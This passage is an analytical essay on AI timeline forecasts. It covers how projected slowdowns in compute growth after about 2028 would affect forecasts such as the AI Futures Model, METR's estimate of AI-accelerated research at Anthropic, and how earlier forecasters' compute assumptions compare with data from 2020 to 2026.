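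A simple extrapolation assumes that time horizons keep growing at the same rate in calendar time. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), which announced the group's next model, explains that the AI 2027 version already made a crude allowance for changes in the growth of compute and the research workforce. With median inputs, that version's forecast was January 2027 if each doubling of the time horizon was easier than the last, and September 2028 if all doublings were equally hard.

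The AI 2027 model for takeoff, the period after the superhuman coder, assumed no growth in compute. This doesn't match Dean's forecast, in which the leading company's compute roughly doubles during 2027. But the scenario's takeoff is so short that better algorithms would provide most of the progress under either assumption.

### Compute in the AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project released the AI Futures Model in December 2025. Like Davidson's model, it multiplies training compute by software efficiency to get effective compute, but it sets the training requirement using trends in AI performance instead of comparisons with the brain.

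The inputs that come from outside the model are the leading company's compute and its human workforce, each as a series of values over time. The model divides the compute in fixed proportions between training, experiments and running AI coders. A reader who had discussed the model with its developers summarised its equations in a comment on the announcement. The one that matters most here is

**growth rate of software efficiency = research effort ÷ (software efficiency)^β**

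where β measures how much harder improvements become as software gets better. Research effort depends on how many experiments the company can run and on its "research taste", or skill at choosing and interpreting them. The number of experiments depends in turn on coding labour and experiment compute, both with diminishing returns. In the default settings, ten times as much experiment compute counts as only about 4.5 times as much, and ten times as many coders count as about 3.2 times as many.

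Slower compute growth therefore immediately slows the growth of training compute, and with it effective compute. It also slows software progress over the following years, because research effort has to keep growing to sustain a constant rate of improvement.

As a rough estimate of the second effect, halving compute growth from 0.53 to 0.27 OOMs a year would eventually slow software progress by about 40%. This assumes that coding labour and experiment compute matter equally, research taste stays constant, and the workforce grows 0.2 OOMs a year. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) derives a stronger link from a simpler theory, in which halving compute growth halves time horizon growth.

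To turn effective compute into a date, the developers estimate how much of it an "automated coder" would need. They define this as an AI system good enough at coding that a company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. The developers simulate past progress to find how much effective compute accompanied each time horizon, then extend that relationship to the time horizon they think an automated coder needs. If effective compute grows more slowly, the model predicts a later date for the automated coder.

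### The slowdown and its effects

The developers expect growth in compute and staff to slow because of limits on chip production, investment, recruitment and energy. The AI Futures Project said in a reply to a reader that growth in both inputs becomes slower the further ahead the model projects.

With median inputs, the new model predicts a superhuman coder in December 2031, about five years later than the AI 2027 model did when both assume that time horizon doublings get easier. About one year of the difference comes from slower growth in the leading company's compute and workforce. About another year comes from treating experiment compute as an input to software progress, whereas the old model counted only labour. New estimates of other inputs, mainly for time horizons, add about a year. The remaining two years come from AI contributing less to research before the superhuman coder arrives,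 partly because the old model ignored diminishing returns.

A second calculation gives a similar effect. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) estimated that AI was progressing at about 65% of the scenario's pace. If that pace continued, the scenario's 2027 takeoff would instead run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Using the new model to allow for slower growth in training compute and staff moved the start to mid-2028 and the end to mid-2030, delays of roughly six months and a year.

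Takeoff also takes longer if AI arrives later, when compute is growing more slowly. A reader changed the setting for how much easier each time horizon doubling is than the last, and the time from automated coder to superintelligence rose from 2.7 years to more than 4, although this setting was supposed to matter only before takeoff. One of the developers suspected that the change had simply pushed takeoff into a period of slower compute growth. Two quite different settings that both put the automated coder around the start of 2040 gave the same takeoff length, 4 years and 2 months, which supports this explanation. The developer noted that the settings could also affect takeoff through the way the model automates coding, but guessed that compute mattered more.

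Unlike Davidson's model, the AI Futures Model leaves out AI's effect on chip design and economic growth, which would let compute grow faster during takeoff. Its developers think it therefore underestimates the chance of a takeoff lasting less than ten years. Mainly for this reason, Lifland raised the probability of going from automated coder to superintelligence within three years from the model's 43% to 60%.

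### The updates of 2026

The developers adjust the model's results to account for evidence and possible mistakes that the model leaves out. In December 2025, Kokotajlo's median date for the automated coder was 2030 and Lifland's was mid-2032. In 2026, both moved their dates earlier, mostly for reasons unrelated to compute.

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in April, moved Kokotajlo's median to mid-2028 and Lifland's to mid-2030. Recent AI models had continued a fast trend in time horizons. Kokotajlo now estimated that time horizons were doubling every 4 months and Lifland every 4.5, down from 5.5 months before. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the time horizon an automated coder would need, from three years to one.

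In August, the AI Futures Project added two other ways to estimate the requirement, using AI companies' revenue and the speed-up that AI gives to programmers. All three methods gave similar dates, and the medians became slightly earlier. The project also began to simulate the training run a company needs before it can use an improved algorithm in its best model. This made the predicted takeoff somewhat slower.

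The largest revision came on 10 November. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took this to mean that AI was speeding up overall progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November.

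The forecasters now focused on the superhuman AI researcher, the point at which a company would rather use only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers working without AI. All of them expected it to arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. Kokotajlo, previously the most bullish, had given a 50% chance of it arriving before 2029. The forecasters also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would match or exceed top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks before 2028.

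When Lifland and colleagues kept only the simulations in which AI was already speeding up progress 1.7-fold, the median date for the superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. A simple extrapolation of research taste gave July or September, and other methods gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028. With dates this early, the assumed slowdown in compute growth has little time to take effect.

The three forecasts treat compute growth as follows:

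| Forecast | Growth rate | Basis | When growth slows | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Situational Awareness* (2024) | 0.5 OOMs a year for training compute | Epoch AI's long-run deep-learning trend | Around 2030 | Spending limits and one-off gains from specialised chips |
| AI 2027 (2025) | 0.35 OOMs a year for the world's chips, 0.53 for the leading company | Chip trends, expansion in 2023–2024 and suppliers' plans | After 2027 | Chip factory capacity |
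| AI Futures Model (2025–2026) | Varies by year, slower than in the AI 2027 timelines model | The developers' projections from December 2025 | Gradually, more with each year ahead | Chips, investment, recruitment and energy |

### Objections to the compute inputs

In August 2026, Brendan Halstead, one of the model's developers, described its input series as "somewhat rough" and noted that nobody had updated them since December. Halstead had since become more optimistic about companies' capital spending. The series also didn't account precisely for a rumoured pre-training backlog, which might let companies progress faster than the trend in 2026. Both points suggest that the model's near-term compute growth was too slow.

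The reader who summarised the equations asked why the model divides compute in fixed proportions rather than assuming that companies optimise the division. One of the developers replied that they had expected this to matter less than other improvements, and that it wasn't clear what the best division would mean. A company trying to maximise its effective compute at the end of the year would use all its compute for experiments and then, at some point, switch entirely to training, which is unrealistic.

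The fixed division became more important after the November update, because a company may respond to automation by running more experiments. *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that this could explain much of Anthropic's acceleration. METR had found that faster growth in training compute wasn't a large part of the explanation, but it hadn't ruled out experiment compute. When AI makes researchers more productive, it is worth giving them more compute. According to a model by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, experiment compute at twice its trend level would make overall progress 1.24 times as fast, even with no additional help from AI.

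Dean's forecast supports Tadepalli's expectation. In it, the leading company increases the share of compute for experiments from 6% in 2026 to 35% in late 2027, for much the same reason. But doubling experiment compute would explain only part of METR's estimate. If progress is twice as fast and experiment compute contributes a factor of 1.24, other causes have to contribute a factor of 1.6. Tadepalli expects experiment compute and AI assistance to be about equally important, so each would have to contribute a factor of about 1.4. Experiment compute would then have to be about three times its trend level, if every doubling had the same effect.

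Tadepalli also doubts that AI had made researchers productive enough to explain the rest. In Greenblatt's model, a sevenfold speed-up for each researcher would produce about a 1.6-fold acceleration overall, but it would also imply that Anthropic would rather lose 91% of its experiment compute than give up its best AI models. When OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, the median respondent would give up 30% of their team's compute to keep using frontier AI instead of an older model. Tadepalli calculates that this implies a speed-up of only about 1.3 times for each researcher and a 1.10- to 1.12-fold acceleration overall. Tadepalli thinks the true effect at Anthropic is only a little larger.

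The distinction matters for the forecast because the two causes should have different effects over time. An acceleration caused by better AI can reinforce itself, since faster research produces better AI. A company can also speed up research by moving compute into experiments, but only until it has no more to move. After that, the compute it uses for experiments can grow no faster than its total supply of chips.

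## Estimates of when compute growth will slow, and what that does to progress

Earlier forecasters estimated when compute growth would slow by asking when a single training run would cost 1% of US GDP or more. Since 2024, most forecasters have looked at what larger runs need, such as electricity, chips and data, and at how much money investors will commit before they see a return.

### Physical limits up to 2030

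In 2024, Epoch AI asked whether training compute could keep growing 4× a year until 2030. The largest runs then used about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so six more years at that rate would lead to 2 × 10²⁹. The researchers estimated the largest run that each of four constraints would allow in 2030:

| Constraint | Supply available to one developer | Largest run, in FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Power at a single campus | 1–5 GW | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
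| Power across several sites | 2–45 GW | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20–400 million H100-equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Training data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Communication delays between chips | – | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

"Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?" expected power to become a constraint first. Training Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP and 27 MW of power, and a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would be 5,000 times larger. But chips would probably become four times as energy-efficient by 2030, less precise arithmetic would double efficiency again, and runs would last three times as long. The power needed would therefore rise only about 200-fold, to 6 GW.

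To see whether one company could get that much power, the researchers projected that US data-centre capacity would grow 15% a year, from 40 GW to about 90 GW. Other uses would take 60 GW, leaving 30 GW for AI. If the largest company had a third of that and used 80% of its share for one training run, the run would have 8 GW.

Chips were the next constraint. A training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need almost 20 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI expected production of AI chips to grow 30–100% a year, which in the median case would allow a run of 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

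The data estimate was the most uncertain. The web contains about 500 trillion tokens of text (a token is a word or part of one), roughly 30 times the largest training set of the time. Developers usually enlarge the model along with the dataset, so this much text could support a training run of up to 8 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Images and video might raise that limit tenfold.

Epoch AI concluded that training runs of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would be feasible by 2030, so there was no clear physical reason for the trend to break before then. The chips and buildings for such a run would cost hundreds of billions of dollars, and Epoch AI left open whether anyone would pay for them. Its September 2025 report, *AI in 2030*, again projected that growth would continue through 2030. The report listed investor sentiment, regulation and shortages of chips or energy among the most credible reasons growth might depart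 from the trend.

If training compute instead grows 5× a year from Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in mid-2025, it will reach 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in early 2029. The ceiling for 2030 might therefore start to limit growth a year early.

Training runs may stop getting longer even sooner. Epoch AI found that the length of leading language models' training runs had grown 1.4× a year since 2020, and estimated that runs longer than about nine months aren't worthwhile. On current trends, developers will reach that length around 2027 (90% interval 2025 to 2029). If runs then stopped getting longer, growth in training compute would fall from 5× a year to 3.6×, unless developers added chips faster.

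### Longer lead times

Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho expected a slowdown well before these limits. In Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (2025), they argued that investors don't know what returns to expect from much larger models. They will therefore pay for one increase, see what the resulting products earn, and then decide on the next. But each increase takes longer to build than the last:

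| Main task | Company's investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | under $30 million | almost none |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | 6 months |
| Building a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Building a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Building a new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

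Lead times grow by about a year for every tenfold increase in compute. OpenAI had more than $15 billion worth of compute in 2025, and its spending was growing about 2.2× a year. At that rate it would have a trillion dollars' worth around 2030. Edelman and Ho estimated that longer lead times would delay the trillion-dollar mark to about 2035, with growth averaging about 1.5× a year.

The five-year delay is larger than the increase in lead time. Investment grows by 1.8 OOMs between $15 billion and $1 trillion, so the lead time rises by less than two years. The delays add up because each round of investment starts only after the one before it. A rough reconstruction assumes that the time needed for each doubling rises in proportion to the lead time. The trillion-dollar date then moves to 2035 if the lead time starts at one year, and to 2033 if it starts at two. The size of the slowdown therefore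 depends on the initial lead time, which is hard to determine.

Lead times can also shrink. xAI built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days, when one to two years is typical. Developers can apply for permits before they have funding, and with better benchmarks, investors might learn what a model is worth before it goes on sale. Edelman and Ho thought the effect might be half as large as they estimated, but they did not expect it to disappear.

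Their argument applies most directly to a company's total compute. They thought developers could keep increasing training compute 5× a year for another one or two years by giving training a larger share of the total.

### Budgets after 2028

Vladimir Nesov's *Slowdown After 2028* derives a similar date from the cost of training systems, including their chips, buildings, power and networking. The system used to train GPT-4 in 2022 could perform about 7 × 10¹⁸ operations per second. The system OpenAI planned to use in Abilene, Texas, in 2026 would perform about 1.1 × 10²¹. That is roughly a 160-fold increase in four years, or 3.55× a year.

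The cost of a leading system was also rising by about 2.35× a year, from $4–5 billion in 2024 to a projected $22–28 billion for the Abilene site. At that pace, a system would cost $140 billion in 2028, which Nesov found borderline plausible, and $770 billion in 2030, which he thought nobody would pay unless AI had become much more capable by then.

If spending stops rising, compute can grow only as fast as price-performance, about 1.4× a year. Training systems would become about 2,000 times as powerful between 2022 and 2028, but the next 2,000-fold increase would take 22 years.

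One reader thought this overstated the slowdown and instead estimated growth from chip supply, using the same near-term growth rates as Dean's supplement to *AI 2027*. The reader suggested that in the long run, production might grow 1.3× a year and chip efficiency 1.2×, or 1.56× together, and that chip designers' profit margins would fall if demand stopped outpacing supply. Nesov replied that even eliminating those margins would save less than three years. He later accepted that company budgets might still grow about 1.1× a year, which gives nearly the same total as the reader's estimate and brings the second 2,000-fold increase forward to about 2045. Compute would still grow much more slowly than in the 2020s.

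Nesov also expected text to run out sooner than Epoch AI did. Many recent models are sparse "mixtures of experts", which use only some of their parameters for each token. This saves compute, but the models need more data to train efficiently. Nesov estimated that a very sparse model trained with 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 2028 would ideally use 1,400 trillion tokens. Developers might have 100 trillion tokens of good text and would have to repeat them 14 times.

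*Model size scaling in 2023-2031* (2026) gives a lower estimate. It puts the pretraining compute of a leading 2028 model at about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, 15 times its figure of 1.3 × 10²⁷ for a leading 2026 model. The 2028 model would need 4.5 times as much data as it would have, and this shortage would cancel part of the benefit of a sparser design.

### Revisions from 2026 data

Spending hasn't slowed yet. According to *AI scaling*, Epoch AI's page of recent findings, OpenAI's compute spending is growing 3× a year and Anthropic's 4×, both faster than the 2.2× annual growth that Edelman and Ho expected to slow. The record for computing capacity at a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. These figures are evidence against a slowdown in 2025 or 2026, though much of the construction finished in those years results from earlier decisions.

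The same figures make a slowdown around 2028 or 2029 more likely. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. If that kept growing 4× a year, its annual spending would reach $1 trillion around the end of 2028. The supply of chips would also limit growth at about that time. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used 20–30% of the world's AI compute in 2025. If their combined compute grows 4× a year and the world's grows 2.5×, a 25% share in 2025 would reach 100% in 2028.

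Faster revenue growth could postpone the budget limit but wouldn't directly relieve the shortage of chips. Todd calculated in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2× in 2024, 4.7× in 2025 and at an annualised rate of 8× in early 2026. An AI company earning about a trillion dollars a year could probably afford one more large increase in compute after 2028, but it would still need enough factories to make the chips.

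### From slower compute to slower progress

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, by Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker, combines the direct effect of slower compute growth on capability, measured by METR's time horizon, with its effect through algorithms. The AI Futures Model also includes both effects.

They first assumed that the time horizon depends on effective compute. Its growth rate is then

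**time horizon growth = s × (training compute growth + algorithmic growth)**

where s is the percentage by which the time horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1%.

They then assumed that algorithmic progress depends on experimental compute and that new ideas may become harder to find as algorithms improve. If experimental compute grows at a steady rate, algorithmic growth settles at a fixed multiple of it:

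**algorithmic growth = r × experimental compute growth**

where r is higher if experiments are more productive, and lower if ideas become harder to find more quickly.

If both kinds of compute grow at the same rate, the time horizon grows s × (1 + r) times as fast as compute. Halving compute growth therefore halves time horizon growth, provided s stays constant. The researchers inferred that it does because compute and time horizons both grew steadily from 2019 to 2025.

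The paper gives s as about 0.45 and r as about 0.95. If compute quadruples each year, the formulas then imply that the time horizon doubles about every 7 months, the rate METR measured for 2019–2025. If compute only doubles each year, the time horizon doubles about every 14 months.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker also tested whether s is constant by comparing models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, since models in the same family share the same algorithms. Time horizon rose with training compute in roughly a straight line on a logarithmic plot, over about four orders of magnitude. A single slope for every model and benchmark explained 91% of the remaining variation, or 95% after adjusting for how efficiently developers had divided compute between model size and data. The researchers didn't consider this decisive, because the test covered only two families and the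 line flattened slightly at the top.

### The projected delays

The researchers projected future compute from OpenAI's own spending forecast to 2030, which *The Information* reported in September 2025. They assumed that compute per dollar would keep improving at its 2018–2025 rate, and that compute growth after 2030 would stay at its 2029–2030 rate. In this projection, OpenAI's compute grows at about its historical rate until 2028 and then more slowly.

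With the slowdown in compute growth, an AI that completes one-week tasks half the time arrives about 2 years later than if the old trend had continued. For one-month tasks at the same reliability, the date moves from 2029 to 2033. At 80% reliability, the delay for one-month tasks is 7 years. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress toward them has to happen after growth has slowed.

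The delays grow if compute has diminishing returns. When the researchers let s fall as compute rises, in line with the slight flattening in their data, the delay for one-week tasks grew from 2 years to 7.

The assumption of steady progress has since weakened. *METR Time Horizons*, a 2026 post, finds that time horizons are now growing about 10× a year, compared with about 3× before 2024. It attributes much of the speedup to a one-off increase in reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and expects growth to slow again in 2026 or 2027, when this training takes up a sizeable share of compute. In Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, three of four measures showed progress 2 to 3 times as fast for models that reason step by step before answering, while the fourth showed no acceleration. If capability can speed up this much without a matching rise in compute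 growth, past ratios between the two are less reliable for forecasting.

The researchers also thought algorithmic progress would adjust to slower compute growth within months, and left out the delay for simplicity. A commenter on Nesov's post suggested a much longer lag, because companies need time to learn how to run their largest training runs well and could find better uses for the compute and staff they already had. The commenter guessed, with low confidence, that if all growth in compute and hiring stopped, algorithmic progress would take two or three years to fall by half. On that view, a sharp slowdown in compute growth by 2029 wouldn't obviously slow AI until 2031 or 2032.

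### Testing the exclusion of a software feedback loop

Compute is the only input to algorithmic research in the model, so it rules out a feedback loop in which AI improves its own algorithms quickly enough to keep accelerating without more chips. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker acknowledged this and said their forecast holds only until such a loop begins.

They checked what happens if researchers' labour counts too. With labour providing two thirds of the research input and OpenAI's staff growing 1.6× a year, halving compute growth reduced time horizon growth by 45% instead of 50%. But this counts only human staff. On the same figures, if compute would otherwise grow 4× a year, research labour would have to grow six- to sevenfold every year to offset the halving completely. A company can't hire that quickly, so AI would have to supply most of the increase.

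The best evidence on whether AI is doing so comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which prompted the AI Futures Project's November update. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks on the assessment, held about fifteen interviews, and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use.

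The twofold acceleration they estimated applies to well-specified tasks and is relative to the pace of progress from March 2024 to October 2025. Much of the public evidence comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks. Scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gave 1.4, either because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

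METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration in the current pace. Other factors probably contributed in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders can't check much of this, because METR says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says the redactions include the analysis of bottlenecks.

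Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that a doubling of overall progress implies a much larger effect on research labour. Faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration, so algorithms had to improve perhaps 2 to 3 times as fast. If experiments and labour matter equally, multiplying labour by 4 only doubles the speed of algorithmic progress, so a 2- to 3-fold speed-up requires 4 to 9 times as much labour. Because faster research also uses up the easier ideas sooner, Cotra estimated that AI was making Anthropic's researchers about 10 times as productive, close to the 12-fold gain that staff reported informally. Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

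If AI multiplied research labour by ten in about a year, that would exceed the six- to sevenfold growth needed to offset a halving of compute growth. The offset would last only if AI multiplied labour again every year. If the gain stopped at tenfold, progress would get a temporary boost and then slow with compute.

The acceleration may also owe more to compute than METR's estimate suggests. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts AI's share at less than half after counting the extra compute for experiments. The calculation uses Greenblatt's formula, in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If labour and experimental compute rise by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. Multiplying METR's 80% by 0.55 would give AI a share of about 44%. If so, a shortage of chips would remove much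 of the acceleration.

Everything METR observed happened while Anthropic's compute was growing quickly, so the assessment can't show that software progress would keep accelerating without that growth. Whether it would depends partly on how researchers discover improvements. Josephson writes in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* that a key question is whether ideas that work in small models also work in large ones. If they do, AI researchers can test many ideas with little compute. If the most important improvements show their value only in large training runs, a shortage of compute will hold back even very productive researchers.

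METR's findings still make the basic model's exclusion of labour hard to accept as a default assumption. Even if Tadepalli is right, AI labour explains a large part of a twofold acceleration. The delays the model predicts are a reasonable estimate of what slower compute growth would do if AI's contribution to research stopped growing, but they aren't a good central forecast for the next few years.

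### Why the yearly chance of advanced AI could peak

In 2025 Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and careers, argued that the next five years were unusually important for AI timelines. Training compute was growing about 4× a year and algorithmic efficiency about 3×, so effective compute was growing about 12× a year. By 2028, a model could have 300,000 times the effective compute of GPT-4, the same increase as from GPT-2 to GPT-4. Todd estimated that training it would cost about $6 billion, the next generation $130 billion in 2031, and the one after that a couple of trillion dollars in 2034. Spending and research staff couldn't keep growing at these rates much beyond 2030, so either AI would soon be good enough to speed up its own development or progress would probably slow considerably.

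This affects the whole shape of a forecast. Suppose the requirement for advanced AI is equally likely to fall anywhere within the next 10 OOMs of effective compute. The chance that AI arrives in a given year is then proportional to the number of OOMs that developers cross in that year. The example below uses Nesov's rates for compute and the 8-month halving time for algorithms:

| Period | Compute, OOMs a year | Algorithms, OOMs a year | Chance of arrival per year |
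|---|---|---|---|
| Before the slowdown | 0.55 | 0.45 | 10% |
| After it, with algorithms unaffected | 0.15 | 0.45 | 6% |
| After it, with algorithms slowing in proportion | 0.15 | 0.12 | about 3% |

In this example, the yearly chance stays flat and then drops. If the forecaster also thinks the next OOM or two are less likely to be enough than those after them, the chance rises until the slowdown and then falls. Cotra's 2022 forecast had a similar shape for the same reason, but it peaked in the late 2030s.

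One commenter thought Todd's cost estimates were far too low. GPT generations had traditionally differed by a factor of 100 in raw compute, which would put "GPT-6" at 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. A system that could train it in four months in 2028 would cost about $360 billion. Much of this disagreement is about definitions. Todd counted algorithmic progress towards the 300,000-fold increase, so his model would need only about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP. At the commenter's prices, a system to train it would cost around $40 billion, and a single run would use that system for only a few months of its working life.

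The commenter also objected that many algorithmic gains apply only to particular skills or kinds of data, or disappear at larger scales. Perhaps only 1.5× a year would last over many OOMs, instead of Todd's 3×. This would make advanced AI arrive later, but it would also strengthen the argument for a peak. If compute growth falls from 4× to 1.4× a year, the number of OOMs of effective compute added each year falls by about 42% with Todd's algorithmic rate and by about 59% with the commenter's.

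Uncertainty about when the slowdown will begin weakens the argument. If the slowdown could begin at any time between 2028 and 2034, the average chance of arrival declines gradually over those years. A lag of two or three years between compute and algorithms delays the decline further. The slowdown also depends partly on progress, because investors are more likely to stop increasing their spending if AI has disappointed them. A low chance of arrival in the 2030s therefore partly reflects the evidence of disappointing progress that a funding slowdown would provide, as well as the loss of compute growth.

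AI's contribution to research could move the peak earlier. In a November 2026 post that Mowshowitz quotes, Todd extrapolated Anthropic's internal data on research automation and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. That is at least a year before compute growth would slow according to the budget and chip calculations above.

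## Assumed growth compared with actual growth from 2020 to 2026

A slowdown around 2028 is still a forecast, but forecasters' assumptions about the early 2020s can now be checked against six years of data. The table compares the inputs of Cotra's and Davidson's models with Epoch AI's estimates, all as yearly multiples.

| Input | Cotra | Davidson, 2022–2030 | Epoch AI's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
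| Spending on the largest run | 4× until 2025, then 1.4× | 2.1× | 3.5× (November 2026) |
| Compute per dollar | 1.3× | 1.3× | 1.49× since 2023 (November 2026) |
| Length of training runs | not separate | not separate | 1.4× since 2020 |
| Raw training compute | 5.2× until 2025, then 1.9× | 2.8× | 5× since 2020 (November 2026) |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1.2–1.4× | 1.3× | about 3× for pre-training (2024), perhaps 10× for all training (February 2026) |

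### The cost of the largest run

Developers rarely publish what a training run cost, so checking Cotra's forecast of a $1 billion run in 2025 requires an estimate. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, convert FLOP into dollars with the formula

**cost = FLOP ÷ (peak speed of one chip × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour**

where utilisation is the fraction of its peak speed that a chip reaches in practice. They assume a peak speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, utilisation of 15–35% in pre-training and a rental price of $1.50–3.00 an hour.

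At 25% utilisation and $2 per chip-hour, Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would take 560 million chip-hours and cost $1.1 billion. The ends of the two ranges give costs of $0.6 billion and $2.8 billion. Denain and Wu chose low utilisation figures because they were studying Chinese companies, whose H800 chips have slower memory and connections than the H100, so Grok 4 may have cost less. But chips reach lower utilisation in reinforcement learning than in pre-training, which would raise the cost. Adjusting for inflation to the 2020 dollars Cotra used lowers the central figure by about a fifth. Cotra's $1 billion was therefore about right, although the 2022 update had made it seem slightly less likely.

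Spending, however, was at first lower than Cotra expected. Cotra predicted a training run costing at least $80 million by the end of 2021, but Google's PaLM cost only about $10 million in 2022. GPT-4, which OpenAI trained that year and released in 2023, probably cost about $50 million. The cost of the largest run then rose about twentyfold in three years.

Davidson's forecast was much too low. A 400-fold rise from $10 million in 2022 to $4 billion in 2030 implies that the largest run of 2025 would cost about $95 million, but Grok 4 probably cost around twelve times that. If costs keep rising 3.5× a year from Grok 4's level, the largest run will reach $4 billion in 2026, four years early. Even if the largest run of 2026 took only 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, the lower figure used above for a leading model, it would cost $2–3 billion. Part of the error came from Davidson's starting point, because a run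 larger than any then known had already happened by 2022.

### Hardware prices and the length of runs

Cotra and Davidson both expected a dollar to buy about 1.3× as much compute each year. Epoch AI's estimate since 2023 is higher, at 1.49×, but performance per dollar barely changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. A trend fitted to three years that include one such jump could easily be too steep. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that, over a longer period, AI chips have become about 30% more cost-effective each year, almost exactly what Cotra assumed.

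Price levels also match Cotra's original report. The central assumptions for Grok 4 give 4.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, compared with Cotra's 4 × 10¹⁷ for 2025. The 2022 update assumed compute would be nearly ten times cheaper than the original report did, which now looks too optimistic, at least for a developer that rents its chips at market rates. A company that owns its chips and uses them efficiently would get more FLOP per dollar.

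Rental prices can also rise while chip performance improves. Epoch AI reports that the price of a chip-hour rose about 30% in early 2026 because demand was growing faster than supply. A model with a smooth technological trend in price-performance leaves out such shortages, which matter most when developers are trying to scale up quickly.

Neither Cotra nor Davidson forecast the length of training runs separately, though it has grown 1.4× a year since 2020 (90% confidence interval 1.3× to 1.5×), according to Epoch AI. Cotra forecast the total cost of a run's compute, and using the same chips for twice as long costs twice as much, so the growth in length is already part of the growth in spending. It has to be counted separately only in a calculation that starts from the number of chips.

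### Raw training compute

Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of leading language models has grown 4× to 6× a year since 2020 (90% confidence interval). GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train in 2020, and Grok 4 took about 1,600 times as much five years later. That is growth of 4.3× a year, which is within Epoch's range.

Cotra's inputs for 2020–2025 implied that raw compute would grow 5.2× a year, which was accurate. The period for testing her slower rate of 1.9× a year has only just begun. Davidson's rate of 2.8× a year was too low from the start.

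Later forecasts were less accurate than Cotra's, even though the forecasters had more recent data. Epoch AI's 2022 projection for 2025 had a median of 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP and an upper bound of 1.4 × 10²⁶, but Grok 4 used more than three times that upper bound. Aschenbrenner's rate of 0.5 orders of magnitude a year, or 3.2×, was also below the measured trend. *AI 2027* overestimated compute by assuming that a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP, twice the size of Grok 4's, would end in May 2025.

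### Algorithmic progress

The largest error was in the assumed rate of algorithmic progress. According to Astral Codex Ten's retrospective, Cotra and Davidson assumed that algorithms would improve by roughly 30% a year, but the measured improvement was 200%, or threefold. Alexander attributes the difference mainly to the choice of task. By the end of the image classification study that Cotra relied on, matching AlexNet was easy, and researchers had already made most of the available improvements on that task. Progress was faster on the hardest tasks, where there was more left to discover.

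Cotra's adjustment made the error larger. The study's 16-month halving time is equivalent to 1.7× a year, but Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI, at 1.3× a year. On a logarithmic scale, this adjustment accounts for about 30% of the gap between 1.3× and 3×, and the study's low estimate accounts for the rest.

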